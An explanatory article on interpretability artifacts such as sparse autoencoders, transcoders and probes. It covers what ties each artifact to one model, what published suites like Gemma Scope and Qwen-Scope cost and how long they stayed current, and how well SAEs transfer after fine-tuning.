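# Reusing sparse autoencoders and other interpretability artifacts when the model changes

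## What are these artifacts, and why does each belong to one model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the computations inside it. Researchers can inspect every number a language model computes, but the numbers are unlabelled. To interpret them, researchers build tools such as small networks that break a model's internal state into recognisable concepts, classifiers that detect a single property, and diagrams of the steps behind one answer. An artifact is any such tool trained or built for one particular model.

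Developers often fine-tune their models (train them further on new data) or replace them with successors, and the artifacts for the old version may then fail, work only partly, or need retraining. This matters most for artifacts that take a lot of work to build, because it can decide whether that work was worth doing. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models as a suite, a set of artifacts that covers many layers or sizes of a model family. They describe sparse autoencoders as more expensive and difficult to train than older techniques. How much of that work can be reused when the model changes depends on what ties an artifact to its model, which in turn depends on how a language model stores its intermediate results.

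### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The attention sublayer of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network) then processes each token's vector on its own. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for one layer in this form:

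x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x_pre is the vector that enters the layer and x_next is the vector that leaves it. Both sublayers add to the vector, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier sublayers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer for a given token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream activations each have 512 numbers. In the larger Pythia-410M, they have 1,024.

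Most of the 512 numbers don't stand for a single concept. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space instead of its own axis. So many directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, superposition helps the model only when few of the concepts are present at once.

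### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on exactly that condition. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a latent, with its own index number. Given an activation x of n numbers, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has M rows, one per latent, and M is usually much larger than n. Each row forms a dot product with x, which gives a score for how far x points in a certain direction. The vector b_enc shifts the scores, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder then computes

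x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's score, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU for σ, which replaces negative scores with zero, and penalised the sum of the latents' values. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which also zeroes positive scores below a threshold learned for each latent, and penalised the number of active latents directly. Other designs vary σ and the penalty in other ways.

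As a toy example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, the biases are zero, and σ passes only scores above 4.5. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Only the third score passes, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly x. The latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) could also have reconstructed x exactly, at strengths 3 and 4, but using two latents instead of one would have doubled the penalty on the number of active latents.

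To train a real SAE, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations without changing its weights. Lieberum and colleagues used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE. The training doesn't use a list of concepts, so researchers work out afterwards what each latent stands for, mainly by reading the passages on which it is most active. One latent in the dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues responds to apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". A feature is the concept that people take a latent to represent, in this case "apostrophe". It is an interpretation, which somebody has to record alongside the latent's index number.

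### Transcoders, crosscoders, probes, steering vectors and circuit maps

A transcoder uses the same two formulas as an SAE, but it takes the input x of an MLP sublayer and is trained to match the sublayer's output, so the reconstruction error becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². The training data are pairs of MLP inputs and outputs, again from a frozen model running on text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the usual amount as up to billions of tokens, and uses transcoders for the Qwen-3 models with 163,840 latents each. The design is attractive because it imitates a computation. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of one latent on a latent in a later layer, at the same token, is the earlier latent's value times a dot product of two weight vectors, which is the same for every input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea by having each latent take its input at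 one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

A crosscoder is an SAE that researchers train jointly on activations from several places. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each layer l its own encoder and decoder matrices and a single shared set of latents:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc)

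â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

where a^l is the activation at layer l. The places can also be different models, provided that all of them process the same text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses successive checkpoints, the saved versions of one model's weights during training, to follow features as they form.

A probe is a far simpler artifact. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes a probability such as p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is trained on labeled activations, for example from sentences that a person has marked as positive or negative in sentiment. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted probes of this form to single SAE latents on 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, to see whether the dictionary contained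 concepts they expected to find.

A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a model's activations x while it runs, giving x + αv, to change its behaviour. The scalar α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, such as polite ones, and subtract the average on a contrasting set, such as rude ones.

A circuit map is a graph of the internal components or latents that produce a given behaviour. Once a set of transcoders exists, making a map requires no further training data. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) take one prompt, replace the model's MLPs with a CLT, hold the attention patterns fixed, and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens, and error terms for what the CLT fails to reproduce. Each edge's value is the value of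 its source latent times the weight of the connection. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, they prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour explained. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of a made-up National Digital Analytics Group, the graph shows three main paths, from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer "DAG". Each map is specific to one model, one prompt and one CLT. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model, run in place of the MLPs without error terms, predicted the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts. They therefore check the maps by perturbing latents in the real model, and find the results generally consistent, with some deviations.

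### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers judge SAEs and transcoders mainly by three numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) aimed for an L0 between 10 and 150 in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of up to a million latents. A low L0 makes an activation easier to read but harder to rebuild, so the other two measures mean little without it.

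The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of predicting the average activation every time. Suppose two tokens have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), which has a squared error of 8 for each token. If the SAE returns (3, 0) and (0, 3), its squared error is 1 for each token. The FVU is therefore 1/8, or 0.125, and the SAE explains 87.5% of the variance.

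Added loss measures how much worse the predictions get when a researcher replaces the model's real activations with the reconstructions during a run. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss rises from 2.50 to 2.60, the added loss is 0.10, so the typical probability of the right token has fallen by about 10%.

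SAEs with similar FVU can differ in added loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on the residual stream as for SAEs on the outputs of single sublayers, but consistently higher added loss on the residual stream. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the residual stream, whereas one sublayer's output is a small part of it.

The choice of baseline can also hide how much an SAE degrades the model. When Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% is the model with the activation zeroed out. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

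### What ties an artifact to its model

The crudest tie is width. An encoder for Pythia-70M expects 512 numbers, and its matrix cannot multiply an activation of 1,024.

Each SAE is also tied to one layer of the network, and the choice of layer is partly a matter of judgement. Gao and colleagues picked a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The same concept can look quite different at another layer of the same model. Lindsey and colleagues followed features through an 18-layer model and found that most of them change direction substantially from layer to layer, even where they remain strong. If a new model has a different number of layers, it has no exact counterpart to, say, layer 12 of the old one.

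An artifact also depends, less visibly, on the directions that training happened to assign to concepts in its model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested how arbitrary these directions are. They took a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This changed the direction of the activations, but the model's loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Two models can therefore behave identically even though an SAE trained on one is useless on the other.

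The coordinates do have some meaning in practice. Elhage and colleagues also found that a few dozen of the model's 1,280 coordinates take extreme values, which should not happen if training treated all axes the same. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. This makes some axes special, but it gives no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent a given concept with the same direction.

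A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. In model A, French text pushes the activation along (1, 0) and computer code pushes it along (0, 1). In model B, these directions are swapped. An SAE for model A has a "French" latent with encoder row (1, 0) and a "code" latent with row (0, 1). It uses ReLU for σ and has no biases. A French sentence gives the activation (3, 0) in model A, so the "French" latent has the value 3. The same sentence gives (0, 3) in model B. When the SAE is applied to that activation, the "French" latent is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 and the "code" latent is 3.

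Reconstruction would not reveal this mistake, because the decoder returns 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3), which matches the input exactly even though the label is wrong. Such a clean swap is unlikely in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where a general rotation would usually spoil the reconstruction as well. Still, a low FVU on a new model does not prove that the old labels apply.

A linear map repairs the damage. Let T be the matrix that exchanges the two coordinates. Then T(0, 3) = (3, 0), and the "French" latent reads 3 again. There is no need to convert every activation, because T can go into the encoder once and for all: the row (1, 0) times T is (0, 1), which is the right row for model B. For real models, researchers can run both on the same text and fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each direction, x_A ≈ T x_B + c and x_B ≈ S x_A + e. The converted SAE for model B then has

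W_enc' = W_enc T and b_enc' = b_enc + W_enc c

W_dec' = S W_dec and b_dec' = S b_dec + e

T and S need not be square, so the conversion also works when the model's width changes. But real models are not exact rotated copies of each other, so the fit is imperfect, and the conversion is only as good as the fit. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps of this kind to transfer SAE weights, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes.

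Finally, an artifact is tied to its model by the distribution of activations, meaning how large they are and which ones occur often. If a new model keeps every direction but halves every activation, the vector (3, 4) in the toy SAE example becomes (1.5, 2). The best score drops from 5 to 2.5, below the threshold of 4.5, so the latent does not activate even though the concept is present. Lieberum and colleagues report that even within one model, the size of activations varies over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

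The mix of text also affects how well SAEs work. When the researchers tested their SAEs on different parts of a mixed corpus, added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. They think the multilingual result is probably due to the training text being mostly English. If changing the text can raise added loss even when the model stays the same, old SAEs should also be expected to perform worse on a model that has moved from web documents to conversations.

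### Fine-tuning, new models and new methods

Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights. It turns a base model, pretrained only on general text, into a chat model that follows instructions. The width and number of layers stay the same, and the directions start where pretraining left them, so an old artifact has a fair chance of working and a good chance of being adaptable. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rely on this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, where they take an SAE from before the model was fine-tuned and fine-tune the SAE too, to see which features have changed.

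A model trained from scratch can differ from an earlier one in every respect. Artifacts do not carry over by default, even if the two models have similar names or behaviour, and reusing them requires a fitted map or a dictionary trained on both models. For the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall and colleagues gave their SAEs a warm start, which means that training began from the weights of the SAE for the corresponding base model. But they trained the base models' SAEs from random values, although a complete suite of SAEs already existed for Gemma 2.

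A new interpretability method can make an artifact obsolete even when the model hasn't changed. The SAE still fits the model's activations as well as before, but researchers now want a CLT, or a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words. Ameisen and colleagues say better methods will probably replace their own CLTs. The two Gemma suites also differ in the types of artifact they include. The Gemma 2 release was almost all SAEs, with one set of transcoders for the smallest model. The Gemma 3 release has transcoders for every layer of every model size, crosscoders over four layers of each model, and CLTs for the two smallest models.

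## What does a suite cost, and how long is it used?

A developer that wants a suite for each new model has to pay for each one, and little has been published about the cost. Only the first Gemma suite comes with compute figures. Lieberum and colleagues say in their paper that the suite took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. In the blog post announcing the suite, they say it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, the nine-billion-parameter model that most of the suite describes.

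### Do the two compute figures agree?

The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token: two to run the model, and four to work out how each weight should change. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion. The totals are then

GPT-3: 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²²

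Gemma 2 9B: 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²²

The two figures agree to within rounding. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. The 15% leaves out the compute for producing those predictions, so it overstates the suite's share. If the larger model had three times as many parameters, producing the predictions would take as much compute as the training, and the suite's share would drop to about 7.5%.

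The paper also has enough detail to show where the compute went. For Gemma 2 9B, the team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three places in each of the 42 layers, which makes 126 positions. A residual stream activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, so the encoder and decoder matrices together hold 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 940 million weights. Training them on 8 billion tokens takes

6 × (940 × 10⁶) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

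One training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so a run of this size lasts about 24 hours. The team trained each of the suite's 400-odd SAEs at several levels of sparsity and released over 2,000 in total, about five versions of each. Training five versions at each of 126 positions takes roughly 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half of the compute for the whole suite.

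Collecting the activations takes 0.2% of the suite's compute. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes two FLOP per parameter per token, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. Nearly all the compute therefore goes into fitting the dictionaries. To save much of it, a method for reusing old artifacts has to shorten the fitting runs or make some of them unnecessary.

Storage was the other large expense. Activations at one position in Gemma 2 9B, for 8 billion tokens, take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them for every position in the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes (PiB), and the total reached about 20 PiB, or 22.5 million gigabytes. The team kept the data so that it could retrain SAEs with different settings. It estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. A group that knew its settings in advance could generate activations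 during training instead of storing them. Either way, a new model needs new activations, so the stored 20 PiB can't be reused for it.

### The later suites

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall et al.) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. That is nearly five times the storage of the first suite, whose SAEs had hundreds of billions of parameters in total. The technical paper gives neither the compute nor the number of training tokens, and storage is a poor guide to compute because, unlike compute, it doesn't depend on dictionary size.

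The number of artifacts shows the growth better. The five Gemma 3 models have 188 layers between them. McDougall and colleagues list SAEs at three places in every layer, in two widths and at two levels of sparsity, for a total of 2,256. They also list 1,504 transcoders, which cover every layer in the same widths and sparsities, with and without an extra linear connection from input to output. Each SAE and transcoder also has a version for the chat model, so the every-layer part of the suite contains about 7,500 artifacts. That count excludes the extra widths on four layers of each model, as well as the crosscoders and CLTs, which take far more compute to train than single-layer artifacts.

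Other developers' models have suites too. Llama Scope, which He and colleagues released in 2024 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 256 SAEs and transcoders, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two widths. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 14 groups of SAEs. Each group has one SAE for each layer of its model, which makes 544 SAEs in total, with roughly 250 billion parameters going by the widths in the paper. All of them take the residual stream as input. Two of the seven models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the team added wider dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The paper gives the training settings and the source of the text (in-house pretraining data) but no token count or compute.

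### Costs that nobody has published

Neither Gemma team reports the monetary cost of its suite or the compute used for trial runs. Lieberum and colleagues chose one of their settings after sweeps across several layers and positions, and anyone training a suite for an unfamiliar model would need to run similar sweeps.

Staff time is also missing, although the notes on who did what offer some clues. The first Gemma paper has ten authors and the second has six. According to the second paper, McDougall led most of that project, which used a training codebase that Lieberum and Varma had mainly designed for the first. The second team also kept the first suite's learning rate and batch size and, for single-layer artifacts, its way of dividing the work across chips. So a good deal of code and experience carried over from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, even though the base-model dictionaries didn't. This probably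 saved months, though it doesn't appear in any FLOP count.

The largest gap in the published costs may be the labelling of latents. The first suite has more than 30 million latents, many of them probably duplicates, and human raters judged a sample from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For the second suite, a language model read passages where a latent is active and passages where it isn't, then wrote an explanation. A model was then given the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and had to pick out the ones that activate the latent. At two model calls per latent, labelling the whole first suite this way would take more than 60 million calls. Nobody has published what labelling on that scale costs, or how much of it people then have to check.

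If a retrained dictionary has different latents, or the same latents in a different order, someone has to pay for the labels again, no matter how cheap the retraining was.

### How long each suite described the newest model

The dates show how long a suite lasted before its model had a successor. The Gemma dates come from Google's *Gemma releases*, which Google last updated on May 5, 2026. The dates for Qwen3.5 and the open version of Qwen3.6 come from OproAI's copy of Qwen's news log. Qwen (2026) announced Qwen-Scope on April 30, 2026. Qwen3.6 first appeared on April 2 as a hosted model, which customers could use but not download, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*.

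| Model | Model released | Suite released | Successor released | Wait for the suite | Time as the suite for the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 27, 2024 | July 31, 2024 | March 10, 2025 | 34 days | 222 days |
| Gemma 3 | March 10, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | 284 days | 102 days |
| Gemma 4 | March 31, 2026 | None in Google's log by May 5, 2026 | None in Google's log by May 5, 2026 | – | – |
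| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 30, 2026 | February 16, 2026 | About a year | None |
| Qwen3.5 | February 16, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | April 2, 2026 (hosted); April 16, 2026 (open) | 73 days | None |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2, 2026 (hosted); April 16, 2026 (open) | Not covered by Qwen-Scope | Later in 2026 | – | – |

Gemma Scope came out about a month after the first Gemma 2 models, and on the same day as the smallest one. Gemma 2 was the newest Gemma generation for 256 days, and Gemma Scope was available for 222 of them. Gemma Scope 2 came out more than nine months after Gemma 3, and was available for 102 of the 386 days that Gemma 3 was the newest generation. Qwen-Scope never covered the newest Qwen generation, because Qwen3.6 was already out when it was released. One of the models it covers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had been replaced by a Qwen3.6 model of the same size two weeks earlier.

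Small disagreements about dates don't affect this. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) is dated April 2, two days after the entry in Google's log, and noze gives April 17 for the open version of Qwen3.6. What counts as a successor matters more. Google released variants between its numbered generations, such as Gemma 3n (June 2025), which Gemma Scope 2 doesn't cover. But the first open Qwen3.6 model came in a single size, so the small Qwen3.5 models in the suite may have stayed the newest of their size for longer.

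Three suites are too few to establish a trend, but they show a conflict between releasing a suite quickly and making it thorough, since the suite with the widest coverage had one of the longest waits. The dates are for public releases only. A developer has the weights before anyone else and could train a suite before launch, so its own researchers may have had working artifacts earlier than the dates in the table.

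### Who fills the gap

Independent researchers have started releasing much smaller sets of SAEs for the newer models. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, hosted on Neuronpedia, a website with searchable pages for latents, includes a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B. Like McDougall and colleagues, Chanin used the Matryoshka method, which trains the first latents in a dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. This release may be enough to study one layer in the middle of the model, but it can't replace a suite for tracing a computation from layer to layer.

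An independent release for Qwen3.8-27B does cover every layer. The page for *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes 64 SAEs with 40,960 latents each. Its maker trained each one on 110 million tokens of code and coding instructions, against billions for each SAE in Gemma Scope. By the same arithmetic as before, each SAE has about 420 million weights, and training all 64 took

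64 × 6 × (420 × 10⁶) × (110 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is less than half the compute for one of the 131,000-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope, and a few thousandths of a percent of the compute needed to train a model like Gemma 2 9B. So a suite for a new model can take very little compute if its maker is willing to give up breadth.

The reported FVU is respectable, between 0.06 and 0.23 depending on the layer. But the maker wanted the SAEs specifically to choose features for training a draft model (a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that the large one only has to check them). The SAEs seem to contain useful features for that job. Hiding the 1,000 features most specific to code lowered the share of accepted guesses by 18.3%, while hiding random features had almost no effect. Training past 50 million tokens seems to have made the SAEs worse outside code. On the text that Qwen3.8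 writes while reasoning, the maker's reconstruction score fell by 16% with the final SAEs and by only 8.5% with earlier versions trained on 50 million tokens. Anyone looking for deception or dangerous knowledge in Qwen3.8 would want a dictionary trained on far more varied text, and would have to pay to train it.

People fill the gap piecemeal, each wanting a particular layer or kind of text for their own reasons. Lieberum and colleagues gave the high cost of a comprehensive suite as the main limit on SAE research outside industry, and these releases, limited to what one person can afford, fit that description.

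### Do researchers abandon a suite when its model is superseded?

A suite keeps working after a successor appears. The old weights are still available to download, and Google's documentation still points people working on Gemma 2 to the suite by Lieberum and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that people kept using the first suite after Gemma 3 came out in March 2025. When McDougall and colleagues announced the second suite, they credited the first with making several safety studies possible, and linked to one from July 2025 on training safer models and another from October 2025 on finding secret knowledge in a model. This is weaker evidence than the dates suggest, because the researchers may have chosen their model well before March and finished later. McDougall and colleagues also had an interest in presenting the first suite as a success.

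Researchers were still studying Gemma 2 in 2026. In June of that year, Liu and Han released ICA Lens, a tool that interprets activations with independent component analysis, an old statistical method for separating mixed signals. One version, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* on Hugging Face, was fitted on just one million tokens. It is for the smallest Gemma 2 model, which was by then two generations out of date. Gemma 2 would be a good choice because a new method is easiest to judge on a model for which others have already published dictionaries. But ICA Lens is an alternative to SAEs, so its release doesn't show whether researchers still use the old suite.

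Download counts don't show how long a suite is used. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for ICA Lens or the Qwen3.8 suite. The page *google/gemma-2-2b* from Endor Labs, a software security company, lists 488,701 downloads for the model but doesn't give the period. Most of those people presumably wanted a small language model and never opened an SAE. The count still suggests that plenty of people run Gemma 2 for ordinary purposes, even though it has been superseded.

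Researchers' lists of open problems suggest a gradual move to the newer model. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues asked what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues asked the same question about Gemma 3 4B, and also asked whether the algorithm resembles the one Anthropic's researchers had found in one of their own models. Addition could still be studied in the older model, but researchers move to newer ones partly because more capable models have more behaviour to explain.

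### Research, development and oversight

How much a change of model matters depends on what the suite is used for. A researcher who wants to know how features split as a dictionary grows, or whether a new training method produces better latents, can keep using Gemma 2 for years. An older model even has an advantage for this work, because different groups have used it and their results are comparable. But researchers can't use it to study behaviour it doesn't have. McDougall and colleagues extended their suite to the 27B model because some behaviours only emerge at that size. They cite the example of C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped identify a possible cancer therapy. They note that they didn't train the suite on C2S Scale, so even in this case the tools would describe a related model.

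Some practical uses also survive a change of model, because they use the model to study text rather than studying the model itself. *Qwen-Scope* uses latents to compare benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to score models. It runs every question through a model, records which latents are active on the last token, and uses the resulting set of latents to represent the benchmark. If a small sample of the questions activates most of those latents, the remaining questions are probably redundant. *Qwen-Scope* also uses the same suite to classify toxic text in several languages. A Qwen3 model from 2025 can still do either task after Qwen3.6 is out, as long as it understands the text well enough.

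Debugging is different because it concerns a particular model. The Qwen Team describe a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese when responding to an English prompt. They ranked the latents by their activity on that response, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The response then stayed in English. To fix the same fault in Qwen3.6, an engineer would need to find that model's corresponding latent, which the suite doesn't contain.

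The team also use the SAEs during training. For example, they fine-tune the model with a penalty on language-specific latents to stop it from switching languages. The SAE starts to go out of date as soon as training begins, because every step moves the model a little further from the one the SAE was fitted to.

Auditing and monitoring a deployed model leave the least room for using an older model's suite. An audit based on a Gemma 3 suite does not cover Gemma 4. Suppose a company runs a Gemma 3 chat model and monitors a latent that seems to represent online scams, an example from McDougall and colleagues. The monitor keeps working while the company uses that exact model, even if Google has released three newer ones. If the company switches to Gemma 4, the monitor is no longer valid, and somebody has to build and check a replacement. If that took as long as the 284-day wait for Gemma Scope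 2, the company would have to delay the upgrade, run the new model unmonitored, or find a cheaper substitute, such as a probe trained only to detect scams.

For oversight, the important interval in the table is the wait between a model's release and the release of its suite, because the model is in use without a suite during that time. How long a suite stays the newest matters little to a company that upgrades slowly. Shortening the wait is also the best argument for adapting old artifacts, even where the saving in compute is modest.

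Many SAEs also don't match the model people use even before a successor appears, because people mostly talk to chat models and developers have trained most of these SAEs on base models. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, and the first Gemma suite covers only one chat model, at three of its 42 layers. Gemma Scope 2 is the exception and has artifacts for every chat model in its family. Anyone who wants to examine the chat versions of the other models has to use SAEs trained before the fine-tuning, and those SAEs may not fit the chat versions.

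## Does a sparse autoencoder still work after its model is fine-tuned or compressed?

After a model is fine-tuned, its old SAE usually reconstructs the new activations somewhat worse than an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model would, and occasionally it fails completely. The evidence on this is fairly consistent. It is harder to tell whether the old SAE's latents still pick out the concepts a researcher wants to find, because an SAE can score well on reconstruction and still miss an important concept.

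### The first transfer test

In 2024, interpretability researchers trained a separate SAE on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. Each SAE was trained on the residual stream at a middle layer, using text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English documents. The researchers then used each base model's SAE on the corresponding chat model, and vice versa, and measured the results on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile.

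The table gives all twelve combinations. It leaves out fewer than 1% of the activations, which were too large for the swapped SAEs to reconstruct.

| Model | SAE trained on | SAE used on | L0 | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
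| Mistral-7B | Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Base | 22 | 0.36 | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | Base | 44 | 0.38 | 69.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | Chat | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Chat | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Base | Base | 39 | 0.45 | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2B | Chat | Base | 6,928 | 96.19 | −266,213% |
| Gemma 2B | Chat | Chat | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |
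| Gemma 2B | Base | Chat | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral's chat model, the base model's SAE did slightly worse than the chat model's own SAE. It added 0.10 to the loss rather than 0.08, used more active latents, and explained 60.9% of the variance rather than 69.2%. The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model, where it added 0.28 to the loss, more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE.

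The Qwen results are odder, because the base SAE had a lower added loss on the chat model than the chat model's own SAE (0.24 against 0.43) but explained much less of the variance. The two measures can disagree because added loss counts only the errors that affect the model's predictions. Another possible reason is that Qwen's chat model is bad at predicting web text. Without an SAE, its loss on the Pile was 2.99, against 2.29 for the base model. A reconstruction that pushes its activations back towards those of the base model could therefore improve its predictions. Something like this happened on the user's side of chat conversations, where inserting the base SAE lowered the loss from 4.20 to 3.69, below its level with no SAE. An SAE that changes the predictions so much isn't reproducing the activations faithfully, even if the loss improves.

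The team also tested both SAEs on chat text, using the answers Mistral's chat model gave to about 50 instructions. The base SAE added 0.33 to the loss and explained 49.7% of the variance, while the chat SAE added 0.30 and explained 54.4%. Both explained much less of the variance than they had on the Pile. Moving from web text to conversation therefore reduced performance more than using the wrong model's SAE did.

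### The activations that the test left out

The excluded activations were mostly at the marker that opens each text and at line breaks. In Mistral's chat model they made up 0.22% of tokens. Including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance on that model from 60.9% to 32.2%, raised its added loss from 0.10 to 0.14, and raised its L0 from 126 to 170. Roughly 20,000 latents must have been active on each of these tokens for so few of them to raise the average L0 by 44. On Qwen's chat model, including the excluded activations lowered the base SAE's explained variance to −160.2%, which means it did worse than predicting the average activation every time.

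This could cause false alarms when an old SAE is used as a monitor. If thousands of latents activate at every line break, some will belong to whatever concept the monitor is looking for. But the affected positions are easy to recognise, so a monitor could skip them, and a short run of further training also repaired most of the damage.

### Why transfer failed on Gemma 2B

Skipping tokens doesn't help with Gemma 2B, because the figures in the table already exclude the outliers. The team traced this failure to the weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2B than between the base and fine-tuned versions of other models.

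*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) found the same contrast in two models that other people had fine-tuned for narrower jobs. One was a Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems, and the other was a Gemma 2B trained on Python code. The study used published SAEs for the two base models, at one layer each, and about 256,000 tokens from those SAEs' training text.

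| | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B base | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Added loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Variance explained | 68% | 58% | 97% | −1,027% |
| Latents never active | 0.76% | 0.64% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

On Mistral, fine-tuning hardly changed the loss added by the SAE. On Gemma, the SAE became useless for reconstruction, and nearly half of its latents, which had been inactive on the base model, started to activate. A sample of 100 of these latents activated only weakly, so they probably contributed little to the failure.

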